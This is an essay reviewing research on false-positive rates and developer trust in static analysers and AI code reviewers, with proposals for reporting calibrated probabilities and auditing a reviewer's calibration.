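*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's three attempts to make FindBugs, a static analyser for Java, part of its engineers' work.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night over its entire codebase and listing the warnings on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at them. The dashboard was outside their usual workflow, and sorting new warnings from old ones was a distraction.

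Next, a small team read the new warnings itself and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. The share of reviewed warnings that were right is therefore 44% if a bug report is enough to count, but 16% if a fix is required.

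In the third attempt, which looked much like today's AI review, FindBugs ran on each proposed change and posted its warnings as review comments. It gave each warning a confidence rating, which developers could use to filter the comments. Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost trust in FindBugs because of warnings they saw no reason to act on. Because they could each set their own filters, colleagues looking at the same change also saw different results.

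Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues report in *Tricorder* (2015) that some developers stopped using a tool after they discovered that teammates were submitting new code with the same kinds of warnings they had been fixing. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it just once.

This failure is probably the closest precedent for confidence scores on AI review comments, but it could have had little to do with FindBugs' confidence ratings. Neither paper reports whether the ratings matched how often the warnings were right, and some comments arrived late or out of date because the system couldn't keep up.

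### Tricorder and the 10% ceiling

Google's next system, Tricorder, runs many small analysers and posts their findings during review. Its designers count "effective false positives", which include true warnings that the developer didn't understand and took no action on. They exclude a mistaken warning if the developer makes the suggested edit anyway because it improves the code. Better wording can therefore reduce false positives without any change to the analysis. For one analyser, 75% of the complaints developers filed came from misreading its messages, and clearer text or a link to an explanation resolved them.

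Google allows up to 10% effective false positives in review comments and none in checks that stop a program from compiling. Sadowski and colleagues admit in a footnote that the first author chose the 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", though they think it has turned out to suit developers. People who write an analyser test it on existing code and check a sample of its warnings by hand. Once it is running, developers can click "Not useful" on any comment, and Google calculates

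not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix"),

where each name stands for the number of clicks. A human reviewer clicks "Please fix" to ask the author for a change, and the author clicks "Apply fix" to accept a ready-made edit. A rate of 10% or more puts the analyser on probation, and above 25% Google may switch it off. In 2014, the rate for all analysers together was typically around 5%. One that checks documentation had worked its way off probation when a new bug sent its rate up sharply. Its developer found the cause from the clicks and the complaints, and the fix came out nine weeks after the bug appeared.

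Like Anthropic's "marked incorrect" figure, the not-useful rate leaves out comments that developers ignore, although Google's definition counts those as effective false positives. On an average day, developers clicked "Please fix" 716 times and "Not useful" 48 times, while Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings. Tricorder hid most of these because they were on lines the change didn't touch, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone saw. If developers had ignored as many comments as they clicked on, over half of the comments they saw would have been effective false positives, but the not-useful rate would still have been only 6%. The clicks also miss some useful comments, because many developers fix a problem without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal of annoyance, and the 10% limit can fairly be described as a limit on annoyance.

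Tricorder has no severity or priority ratings. When developers could filter results, they hid the ones they disliked and didn't report the problems. Objective-C developers, for example, hid every result from a style checker that was treating their code as C++. After Google removed the ratings, developers started reporting broken analysers, and Google could fix them.

### Infer at Facebook

Facebook had a similar disappointment with Infer, a static analyser that can follow a fault through several procedures and files. It first ran Infer nightly on the code of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand, thought that fewer than 20% were false, and assigned 20 to 30 findings to the developers who seemed best able to deal with them. The developers acted on almost none. Facebook then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the findings as review comments, and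 the share of findings that developers resolved rose from near zero to over 70%.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. First, a report about old code forces them to stop what they are doing and recall how that code works, whereas during review they already have the change in mind. Second, a finding from a nightly list may go to someone who has never worked on the code, or the person who wrote it may have left the company, whereas a comment on a change reaches the person who has just written it.

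A low false positive rate is therefore not enough to get findings fixed. It is less certain how much of the jump came from timing, because this was a before-and-after comparison and the bugs changed too. The nightly findings were in code that had already been tested and used, so the bugs that mattered most were probably gone. Google's surveys suggest the same effect. Developers considered 74% of the issues flagged at compile time "real problems", compared with 21% of those in code they had already checked in.

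About 80% of Infer's findings were real in both settings, if the team's estimate is right, but developers fixed close to 0% of the findings in the nightly report and more than 70% of those on the review page. A team whose AI reviewer learns its probabilities from fixes would therefore have to recalibrate it after moving its comments from a nightly report to the review page, even though the model is the same.

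Facebook's successful deployment would also have exceeded Google's limit on effective false positives. Developers fixed a little over 70% of the findings, so nearly 30% led to no fix, roughly three times the share Google allows.

### What developers say they will tolerate

Coverity, a company that sells a static analyser, published its experience with false positives in 2010. It found that false positive rates above 30% easily cause problems, and it aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. It usually accepted missing some bugs to raise fewer false alarms. It also described a vicious cycle in which people who distrust the tool dismiss complicated true findings as false, then trust it even less. One customer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. For years, Coverity left out checks for concurrency bugs because too few users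 understood the explanations.

The first few reports matter most, according to Coverity, because people who see about three false ones in a row tend to dismiss the tool. If each report has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others, 8 of every 1,000 new users will begin with three false reports. That number rises to 27 at 30% and 125 at 50%. A reviewer with calibrated probabilities could reduce these numbers by posting only its most probable findings in the first weeks.

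People still use these thresholds. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion of the Linux kernel's AI reviewer Sashiko, mb (2026) asked for Coverity's number. Another reader looked up the figures and added that Coverity's own false positive rate is now "way higher than I would like". The Tricorder paper says that its 10% threshold matches Coverity's, but Coverity's was 20%.

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 replies. When asked for the highest false positive rate they would tolerate, 90% of respondents accepted 5%, 47% accepted 15% and 24% accepted 20%. They split almost evenly on whether a tool should miss some real bugs to avoid false alarms, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferring catching more bugs.

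| Source of the figure | False positives | What counts as false | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At most 10% in review comments | No positive action by the developer | First author's choice, kept because it worked |
| Coverity | Under 20% as a target, over 30% as trouble | The report is wrong, or the user thinks so | Experience with customers |
| Microsoft | 15% acceptable to 47% of respondents | The problem doesn't occur in practice | Survey of 375 developers |
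| Facebook | Under 20% for Infer | The report is wrong | Estimate by Infer's team |

Developers' stated tolerance for false alarms may differ from their reasons for abandoning a tool. Only 9% of the Microsoft respondents had stopped using analysers, mainly because their team no longer required it, they had changed teams or companies, or they couldn't find a suitable tool. But too many false positives ranked third among the difficulties of using an analyser, behind unwanted default checks and badly written warnings, neither of which calibration would fix.

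Christakis and Bird also examined 256 urgent failures in Microsoft's online services. Reliability errors caused 65% of them, yet developers ranked reliability ninth among the types of problem they wanted analysers to find. So developers' reactions may be a poor guide to which findings matter.

### Predictions with nothing to fix

Warnings from defect predictors are harder to act on than those from static analysers because they don't name a fault. Google tried a defect predictor in 2011. According to *What's the problem?* (2011), a repost of the company's announcement, reviewers saw a warning on files that the predictor rated as hot spots. Google hoped they would take more time or hand the file to someone more experienced.

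The predictor came out of a field study at Google, which Peters (2013) summarises in *It Will Never Work in Theory*. The researchers first showed volunteers the results of two existing methods. One kept a running list of files likely to have bugs, and the other ranked files by how many bugs developers had already fixed in them. From the volunteers' reactions, the researchers concluded that a prediction should tell the developer what to do, give an obvious reason and favour files that are causing trouble now. They then improved the ranking method to meet the last two requirements and deployed it across the company. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports "no identifiable change in developer behavior" after the deployment.

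*Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes the person who wrote Google's announcement of the system on why the company turned it off. Developers could do nothing to clear a warning, because even if they found and fixed the bug, the file's recent history kept it on the list. The writer also worried that the warnings would drown out findings from tools such as FindBugs, which developers could act on. Developers had judged the ranking itself fairly good, so better probabilities would probably not have kept the system in use.

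Meta later got a different result by making its risk score trigger extra steps before merging. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial on 15,794 changes, the riskiest 5% over five weeks. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system assigned an additional reviewer and asked the author for a reason if they tried to merge the change without dealing with the risk. Authors could give a reason and merge anyway.

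In the second group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 10% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold, all in relative terms. The time from publishing a change to closing it rose by only 0.45%. So developers respond to a risk score when it comes with an action they can take, even if it doesn't identify a bug.

The trial didn't count defects or outages, so it's unclear whether the code improved. Developers could also clear the warning by lowering the score, which gave them a reason to work on the score itself. The model that produces the score was trained on titles, summaries and test plans as well as code, so a better description might lower the score even if the code stayed the same. If enough developers did that, a given score would no longer correspond to the same risk.

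### When the bugs are serious

Some developers may accept higher false positive rates. O'Callahan (2017) observed in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that people in several projects were going through large numbers of false positives in case some reports were real. One user of an expensive tool complained that it missed obvious bugs and flagged harmless code at random, but found it worthwhile if it caught bugs that people miss. O'Callahan had the impression that tolerance was rising, but wasn't sure what had changed.

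The posting rule already supports such tolerance, since it allows more false alarms when each real finding brings a larger benefit. Facebook accepted more false alarms in security checks than in style checks and sent some security findings to on-call specialists. These specialists look for vulnerabilities all day, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt other work. A team could reasonably use one threshold for its security engineers and another for everyone else.

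Linux kernel developers are similarly divided over Sashiko. Most of the developers pbonzini (2026) had talked to found its false positive rate acceptable. pbonzini likens the effort of handling a false comment to that of answering a maintainer's question, and reports that Sashiko found six things worth changing in a recent set of patches. pm215 (2026) replied that answering a person's question at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false positives are "pure loss". calvinowens (2026), commenting in *Neat*, had often learned something from rejecting false positives, but could see why someone in a hurry would not appreciate that.

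LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton has proposed requiring developers who submit memory-management patches to respond to Sashiko's feedback. When responding is optional, developers who find the comments useless can stop reading them. If they had to answer every comment, fatigue might lead them to answer carelessly.

Sashiko's developers put its false positive rate "well within 20 percent range" after limited manual checks, with most of the false positives in a grey area, according to *Sashiko*, a news report about the tool. That would meet Coverity's target, but individual authors' experiences can differ widely from the average. An analysis summarised in LWN's *Exelbierd* found that most Sashiko reviews don't mention code outside the patch, while those that do often contain several such comments, so a few authors get most of them. Some of these comments may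 be correct but still irritate an author who didn't write the code, much as Infer's nightly findings did.

A company can switch off an analyser, but the maintainers of an open project can't stop strangers from sending them AI-written work. The same news report links to complaints from maintainers of Godot, a game engine, about "draining and demoralizing" AI submissions. If a maintainer receives 100 AI-written bug reports, 5 of them real, and spends 15 minutes on each, finding each real bug takes five hours on average, while the senders may have spent a minute per report. A stated probability would help only if the maintainer had reason to trust it.

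### Reactions to AI review comments

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, compared AI and human comments in the same 51 GitHub repositories over the same periods. They used language models to judge whether later code addressed each comment, after testing the method on 150 comments that people had labelled. Developers addressed 60% of human comments. For the four AI tools with enough data, they addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments, depending on the tool.

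About 40% of the comments from the most widely used AI tool contained no specific suggestion, compared with 20% of human comments. Among the rest, developers acted on 7% of the tool's comments and 75% of the human ones. The two tools that commented on particular lines prompted changes more often than the two that commented on whole files. Short comments, comments containing code and reviews that a developer had requested also led to more changes. The tools mostly used models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current reviewers, but there is no obvious reason for the effects of placement and length to have disappeared.

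Cynthia and colleagues found much higher rates for newer products, with developers marking 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so these rates can't show how much AI review has improved since the older tools. They can't be used to rank the products either, because agreeing to reword a description takes less thought than deciding whether a race condition is real, and Copilot's resolved comments were more often about documentation and alternative ways to write the code. 18% of them were about functional defects, compared with 88% of Cursor's and 89% of Codex's.

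In 114 of the 470 discussions sampled from unresolved comments, developers had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. They said the comment was wrong in 67 and that the code already handled the problem in another 12. In 112, they said they had written the code that way on purpose. Treating all 470 as false alarms would overstate the number of clear mistakes about sixfold. However, developers who reply to comments may differ from those who don't.

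The strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included a ready-made code suggestion. Developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. A reviewer that learned its probabilities from resolved comments would therefore assign a higher probability to the same finding if it came with a suggested edit.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AI and code review using largely the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and repositories they include. Alarm fatigue would make individual developers respond less as false comments accumulate, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues track this. Bugbot's resolution rate rose while Cursor was improving the reviewer, so the rise doesn't rule out alarm fatigue.

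### Believing a false comment

Developers can also trust a reviewer too much. calvinowens said Sashiko correctly identified a problem but proposed confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me". iabervon warned that a convincing false comment could lead someone to break correct code.

Fewer false alarms may make developers more likely to accept comments without checking them. In the example at the start of this section, checking a comment takes 15 minutes. Suppose that acting on a false comment introduces a bug that wastes 120 minutes. If a fraction p of comments are real, accepting them all without checking wastes an average of (1 − p) × 120 minutes per comment, which is less than the 15 minutes of checking once p exceeds 87.5%. A developer who is short of time would then have good reason to ignore comments when fewer than 12.5% are real, check them between 12.5% and 87.5%, and accept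 them without checking above 87.5%.

A reviewer at Google's ceiling for false alarms, with 90% of its findings real, would fall in the last range. For a static analyser that suggests adding a missing bracket, accepting without checking does little harm, and the assumed loss of 120 minutes is far too high. For an AI reviewer that rewrites the logic of a payment system, 120 minutes may be far too low. If a mistaken edit wasted 20 hours, checking would be worthwhile until almost 99% of the comments were real.

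## How a reviewer could report its uncertainty

In the last example, the developer ignores comments with a probability below 12.5% and accepts those above 87.5% without checking them. To apply these thresholds, a developer needs a probability on each comment and has to interpret it correctly.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence ratings such as "85%" and found that they interpreted the numbers differently. Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between interpretations within an hour.

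### Six ways to report the same finding

Suppose the finding about the missing payment check has an 80% chance of being real.

| Form | Example | What the developer learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% likely to be real" | A number to compare with a threshold | It hides how much data is behind it |
| Frequency | "8 of 10 findings like this were real" | The reviewer's record, and the size of the sample | "Like this" can cover very different findings |
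| Words | "Likely" | A rough direction | Readers attach different numbers to the word |
| Bands | "60% to 90%" | Which of a few groups the finding belongs to | Two nearly equal findings can land in different bands |
| Highlighted lines | The retry call in yellow | Where to look | Plain lines look safe, and nobody can highlight missing code |
| Silence below a threshold | No comment | Nothing, unless the developer knows the threshold | It looks the same as a thorough search that found no fault |

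A frequency probably carries the most information, because it shows how many findings the estimate is based on. If 8 of 10 similar findings were real, the true share could easily be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If 800 of 1,000 were real, it is probably between 77% and 82%. Reporting only "80%" leaves out this difference. It is hard, though, to choose which findings to count as similar. In the earlier example, 75 of 100 findings about missing checks were real, but the share was 90% in Python and 60% in Rust, so "75 of 100" would be accurate overall but a poor estimate for either language. No published experiment appears to have tested how developers respond to frequencies in code review.

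Words are the vaguest way to report uncertainty. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fixed scale, "likely" means 66% to 100%. For our developer, that range includes both comments to check and comments to accept unchecked. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether this vagueness changes decisions. They gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Some participants saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others saw a phrase, such as "likely". When the chance was medium or high, those who saw phrases set lower prices, even if they translated the phrase into the intended number. Selling lottery tickets is very different from reviewing code, but a developer might likewise put too little effort into a finding marked "likely".

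Letting the language model pick the word adds another source of error. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models translate phrases like "unlikely" into numbers much as people do, but their prior beliefs about the statement distort the translation. The paper lists five phrases that people read consistently enough for a standard scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One of the five is "possible", although an older synthesis of 20 studies singled it out as the word people disagree about. Hedging in the text of a comment may not help either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedging made users less willing to accept answers without making the users more accurate.

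Probability bands seem a reasonable compromise. At the earlier figure of about 60 labelled findings per probability level, three bands need about 180 findings and ten need about 600. The boundaries should be where the developer's action changes, here near 12.5% and 87.5%. The labels should include the numbers, because a developer could read "high" as either very probable or very serious.

### Highlighting uncertain code

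The best-known experiment on showing uncertainty to programmers concerns code completion. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short Python exercises. Each exercise came with a faulty solution by Codex, an early OpenAI model, and had a ten-minute limit.

Each programmer did three exercises, one of them without highlights. In another, the interface highlighted the tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. In the remaining one, it highlighted the tokens that a programmer would probably edit. To find these, the researchers had six other people repair each solution beforehand and chose whatever at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

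| Result | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were clearly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. The speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting likely edits also led programmers to change more of those tokens. They left 35% unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlights. For improbable tokens, the figures were 74% and 77%, so highlighting them had almost no effect on whether programmers changed them.

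Token probabilities failed because they measure how predictable each token is, not whether the code is correct. Codex assigned low probabilities to variable names, where any name would do, and high probabilities to some of its mistakes. Newer models have the same problem. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that, across four open models and three benchmarks, incorrect programs often had token-level confidence comparable to that of correct ones.

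The highlights on likely edits drew on repairs that six people had already made to the same code. Programmers still rated them only neutral on average, and some said they could see where the trouble was but not what to do about it. A real tool would not have those repairs and would have to predict the edits, and the line-level probes of Gros and Devanbu lost most of their skill on code from real projects.

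In interviews afterwards, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the programmers other designs. Almost all of them disliked exact probabilities for individual tokens, and many preferred darker and lighter shading. Most also disliked a single score for the whole solution, because it didn't help them find the fault. These complaints may apply less to a review comment, which already identifies a fault and its location and needs only one number.

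More detail can also make people less careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model that got half of them wrong. Participants saw the model's uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, for each word, or not at all. Seeing it for each word made them agree with the model more, and seeing it for each step made them search the web less and open fewer sources. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy. The researchers used common methods to estimate uncertainty and did not test how good the estimates were, so better estimates might have helped.

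### Probability, severity and evidence

Suppose a reviewer finds a possible leak of customer data, with a 20% chance of being real, and a definite typo in an error message. If it sorts them by probability, the typo comes before the leak. Sorting by severity puts the leak first, but the developer doesn't learn that it is probably a false alarm.

Multiplying a problem's probability by its severity ranks problems in the right order but hides how likely each one is. For example, a 20% chance of a leak that would take 100 hours to deal with and a definite fault that would take 20 hours both come to 20 expected hours. The developer should simply fix the definite fault, but should check whether the leak is real before working on a fix, since there is an 80% chance that it isn't.

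Separate fields for severity and probability are also easier to correct. If the leaked data turn out to be public, the severity falls but the probability stays at 20%. If a test shows that the data never leave the server, only the probability changes, falling to almost zero. A team can also check the 20% estimate by counting how many findings with that probability are real, but no outcome could show that a combined score of 7 out of 10 was wrong.

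The third field, evidence, should list what the reviewer read, ran and observed. An 80% probability may be based on a crash that anyone can reproduce, or only on how often similar comments have been right, and the developer would check these in different ways.

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence helps. Twenty-four participants decided whether a static analyser's security warnings about a Java web application were real, and proposed fixes. Each used two versions of a tool that explains warnings. In the older version, a language model wrote an explanation from the warning and a snippet of code. In the newer one, an agent had to look up the analyser's rule and read the relevant code, then fill in fixed fields for what the fault is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it.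 The analyser's original message stayed available next to the explanation.

Participants rated the newer version's usability at 85 out of 100, compared with 77 for the older one. The share of their proposed fixes that were correct rose from 19% to 41%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. They judged 53% of warnings correctly with the newer version and 46% with the older one, but most people got through only two or three warnings per tool, so the difference could easily be chance. Their trust in the tool's assessment hardly changed. Evidence therefore seems to help people understand and fix a fault, but it is still unclear whether it helps them tell real faults from false ones. A probability might help with that. Johnson and colleagues include communicating uncertainty in their requirements, but none of their fields contains a probability.

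Explanations can also persuade people of false claims. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions (statements about what the code should do). They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.

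*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) varied how much an AI reviewer explained to 34 participants, who accepted or rejected nine code changes. Average trust was 3.4 out of 5 when the reviewer gave only a recommendation and 4.0 when it gave full explanations linked to the code. Participants followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when it came with reasons but no links. Higher trust and agreement don't show that participants made better decisions, and the study did not test probabilities.

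The evidence field should be short and contain things a developer can check, such as a line of code or the output of a test. The reviewer must also be able to leave it empty, because in an early prototype by Johnson and colleagues, the fixed structure sometimes led the model to explain false positives as if they were real.

### "No issues found" is a forecast

When a reviewer reports no issues and a developer merges the change, the developer is relying on a forecast that the change has no serious defect. The usual message doesn't include a probability for that forecast, and it would look the same if the reviewer had run out of time after checking half the files.

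Developers may take a lack of highlights as a sign that the code is correct, as several of the programmers Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed did. One of the solutions also failed in a rare case that the unit tests didn't cover, and highlights couldn't show this because the necessary code was missing. Three of the nine programmers who saw highlights on likely edits submitted a solution that still had this fault. That is not clearly worse than in the other groups (three of ten and two of eleven), but those three submitted it sooner.

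A reviewer can report no issues even when its own estimates imply a substantial chance that the code has a fault. Suppose it finds five possible faults, each with a 10% chance of being real, and posts only findings with a probability above 11%. It would post nothing, but if the five are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

A clean report should therefore list what the reviewer examined, which kinds of fault it was looking for, and what it withheld. It should also include a measured rate of missed defects, but two such rates are easy to confuse. The reviewer in the first section's example missed 39% of defects, yet only 5.5% of the changes it passed were defective. Someone comparing reviewers needs the first rate, while a developer deciding whether to merge needs the second, which must be measured on similar changes because it depends on how common defects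 are.

### A sample finding and a sample clean report

The entries below are invented. The last column indicates whether a team could fill in the field reliably today.

| Field of the finding | Sample entry | Can current evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | If the bank's reply times out, the code charges the card again without checking whether the first charge went through. | Yes. Reviewers already write such claims, and developers can check them. |
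| Place | payments/retry.py, line 48 | Yes |
| Probability that the fault is real | About 80%. Of 60 similar findings with this score, 48 were real (95% interval: 68% to 88%). | Not yet. Published studies measure confidence in code, so a team would need labels for its own findings. |
| Meaning of "real" | An engineer reproduced the fault or confirmed it by reading the code. | Yes. The team chooses the definition. |
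| Severity if real | High: customers pay twice. | Partly. Products assign grades, but the right grade depends on how the company uses the code. |
| Evidence | Read the function and its three callers. None checks the payment's status. Ran no tests. | Yes, if it comes from the tool's log of files and commands. A model's account of its own reasoning is less reliable. |
| How to settle it | Let a test payment succeed, block the bank's reply, and count the charges. | Partly. A second charge proves the fault, but a single charge doesn't rule it out. |
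| Source of the probability | Reviewer version 3.2, findings from August to October 2026 | Yes, if the supplier announces changes to the model. |

A clean report on a different change to the same system could look like this:

| Field of the clean report | Sample entry | Can current evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No finding reached the posting threshold of 11%. | Partly. The tool can apply the threshold, but the threshold means little until the team has calibrated the probabilities. |
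| Examined | All six changed files and the 11 files that call them. All 212 tests passed. | Yes, from the tool's log. |
| Not examined | One generated file, and the bank's own software | Yes, from the same log. |
| Faults in scope | Logic errors, missing checks and data leaks that the change would introduce | Partly. The supplier knows what it told the model to look for, but needs a detection rate for each kind of fault. |
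| Faults out of scope | Concurrency bugs, slow code, and faults that were already there | Yes |
| Withheld | One candidate, at 3% | Not yet, for the same reason as the probability of a finding. |
| Missed defects | Engineers re-examined 400 similar changes with clean reports and found defects in 22, or 5.5% (95% interval: 4% to 8%). | Not yet. A team can run such a check, but the engineers will miss some defects too, so the true rate is probably higher. |

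Few developers would read all of this for every comment. The fault, probability and severity fit on one line, and the reviewer can show the rest on request. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, only 6 of 16 participants opened the longest explanation, while 12 opened the short notes on individual steps.

### The case against showing numbers

Perhaps the most obvious objection to reporting a probability is that it would look more precise than it is. Lin and colleagues tested confidence scores for vulnerability repairs against whether each repair made progress. After correction, the best-performing scores fell into only two to seven of ten bins, depending on the model. Printing "83%" on such a repair would suggest more precision than the scores have. This is a good reason to round the number or use bands, but a weaker reason to omit it, because the developer would then have to guess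 the probability, probably from how confident the comment sounds.

A more serious objection is that people will rely on the numbers too much. In their main experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or medicine. Most participants also saw a high or low confidence rating that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. A high rating raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Being right raised it by about the same amount, and both effects were small. Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average if it was wrong, and by more if the wrong answer had a high rating.

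This is a strong argument against showing untested numbers, but it has little bearing on calibrated ones. If 95% of the findings marked 95% are real, a developer who fixes a minor one without checking it is using the number sensibly. Developers also see many comments from the same reviewer, whereas these participants saw one answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* concludes from earlier work that feedback on an AI system's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even if that confidence is accurate. Showing the reviewer's record next to the probability would provide some of that feedback.

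*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI model's confidence was overstated, presumably because they had been ignoring good advice. A code reviewer could likewise show 95% when its estimate is 80%, but the developer could then no longer compare the number with a threshold, and would eventually notice that one in five of these findings was false.

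Finally, people may game the numbers. A supplier whose customers prefer confident reviewers has a reason to inflate its probabilities. Scoring every finding with the Brier score removes most of that advantage. If a finding has a true probability p and the reviewer states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. Stating 95% for findings that are real 80% of the time adds 0.0225 to the average score. This works only if the supplier can't choose which findings to score.

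Code authors can game a requirement for a clean report by rerunning the review until they get one. If a reviewer catches a particular defect 61% of the time and the runs are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one of three runs misses it. A team that requires a clean report before merging should therefore keep the results of every run and leave each finding open until someone fixes it or shows that it is false.

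## How calibration could be measured and audited

The sample finding in the last section had a probability of 80% because 48 of 60 similar findings had been real. To get such counts, someone has to collect a reviewer's probabilities and then find out which code really had problems, including code the reviewer did not comment on. No one appears to have published such an audit of any AI code reviewer on the market, but researchers have tried most of the steps.

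### The steps of an audit

Suppose an AI reviewer posts one finding on each of 1,000 changes, stays silent on another 9,000, and suppresses 4,000 candidate findings along the way. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the version of the reviewer and the event that each probability refers to.
2. Log every probability before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Draw random samples of posted findings, suppressed findings and changes with no finding.
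4. Have experts label the samples without seeing the probabilities.
5. Wait a set time for late bugs and add them to the labels.
6. Report reliability diagrams, Brier scores and skill scores with intervals, overall and by language and bug type.

The reviewer's version includes its instructions, filters and posting threshold as well as the model, since changing any of them can change how often its 80% predictions come true. The predicted event needs a definition that two strangers would apply the same way, such as "an engineer reproduced the fault or confirmed it by reading the code". For a whole code change, the definition also needs a time limit, such as "someone found a defect within 12 months".

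The auditor should also choose the bins, groups and sample sizes at this point, and give the document to someone else to keep. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, sealed an experiment's scoring rules in advance but later found that the final version of one rule dated from four minutes after scoring began.

The log has to include candidate comments the reviewer suppressed and changes it didn't comment on, as well as the comments it posted. Most hosted reviewers would fail this requirement because they don't give customers any probabilities. Kwon examined the filter of one production reviewer and found that it keeps no list, count or log of the comments it removes. The log also needs separate entries for individual findings and for the verdict on the whole change, because the two can disagree. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku at its high effort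 setting accepted 28 wrong patches, even though 16 of those reviews named the defect.

The suppressed findings matter because a reviewer can raise its precision by dropping more candidates, as long as the dropped ones are wrong more often than the rest, and precision doesn't show how many real findings were lost. If experts label 250 of the 4,000 suppressed findings and 10 turn out to be real, about 160 real findings never reached a developer. Any combined figure has to weight the samples by the populations they represent. With 250 labels from each group, each labeled posted finding represents 4 posted findings, and each labeled suppressed finding represents 16 suppressed ones.

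Experts should see the findings in random order, without the probability and without knowing whether the reviewer posted them. It also helps to mix in some findings the auditor already knows to be true or false. Kwon did this with an AI scorer, making real findings false by changing one detail, such as the location of the fault. The scorer rejected all 12 altered findings and kept 11 of 12 real ones. Kwon had to rebuild an earlier version of the test because the identification numbers revealed which findings were false. Twelve cases are also too few to rule out that the scorer accepts up to a quarter of such false findings.

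Experts disagree when they judge code and review comments, so an audit should have at least two experts label part of the sample and should publish how often they agreed. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three developers independently labelled 60 review comments, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Without knowing where each patch came from, they would have merged only about 68% of them. Not all of the difference is inconsistency, because the maintainers worked without the usual automated checks and some of the code was old.

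AI models could do much of the labelling if experts check a random sample of the labels. But when Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same comments from nine reviewers, one model rated the largest share useful for every reviewer and another rated the smallest share useful. An auditor who changes the judge between two audits might therefore mistake a difference between judges for a change in the reviewer.

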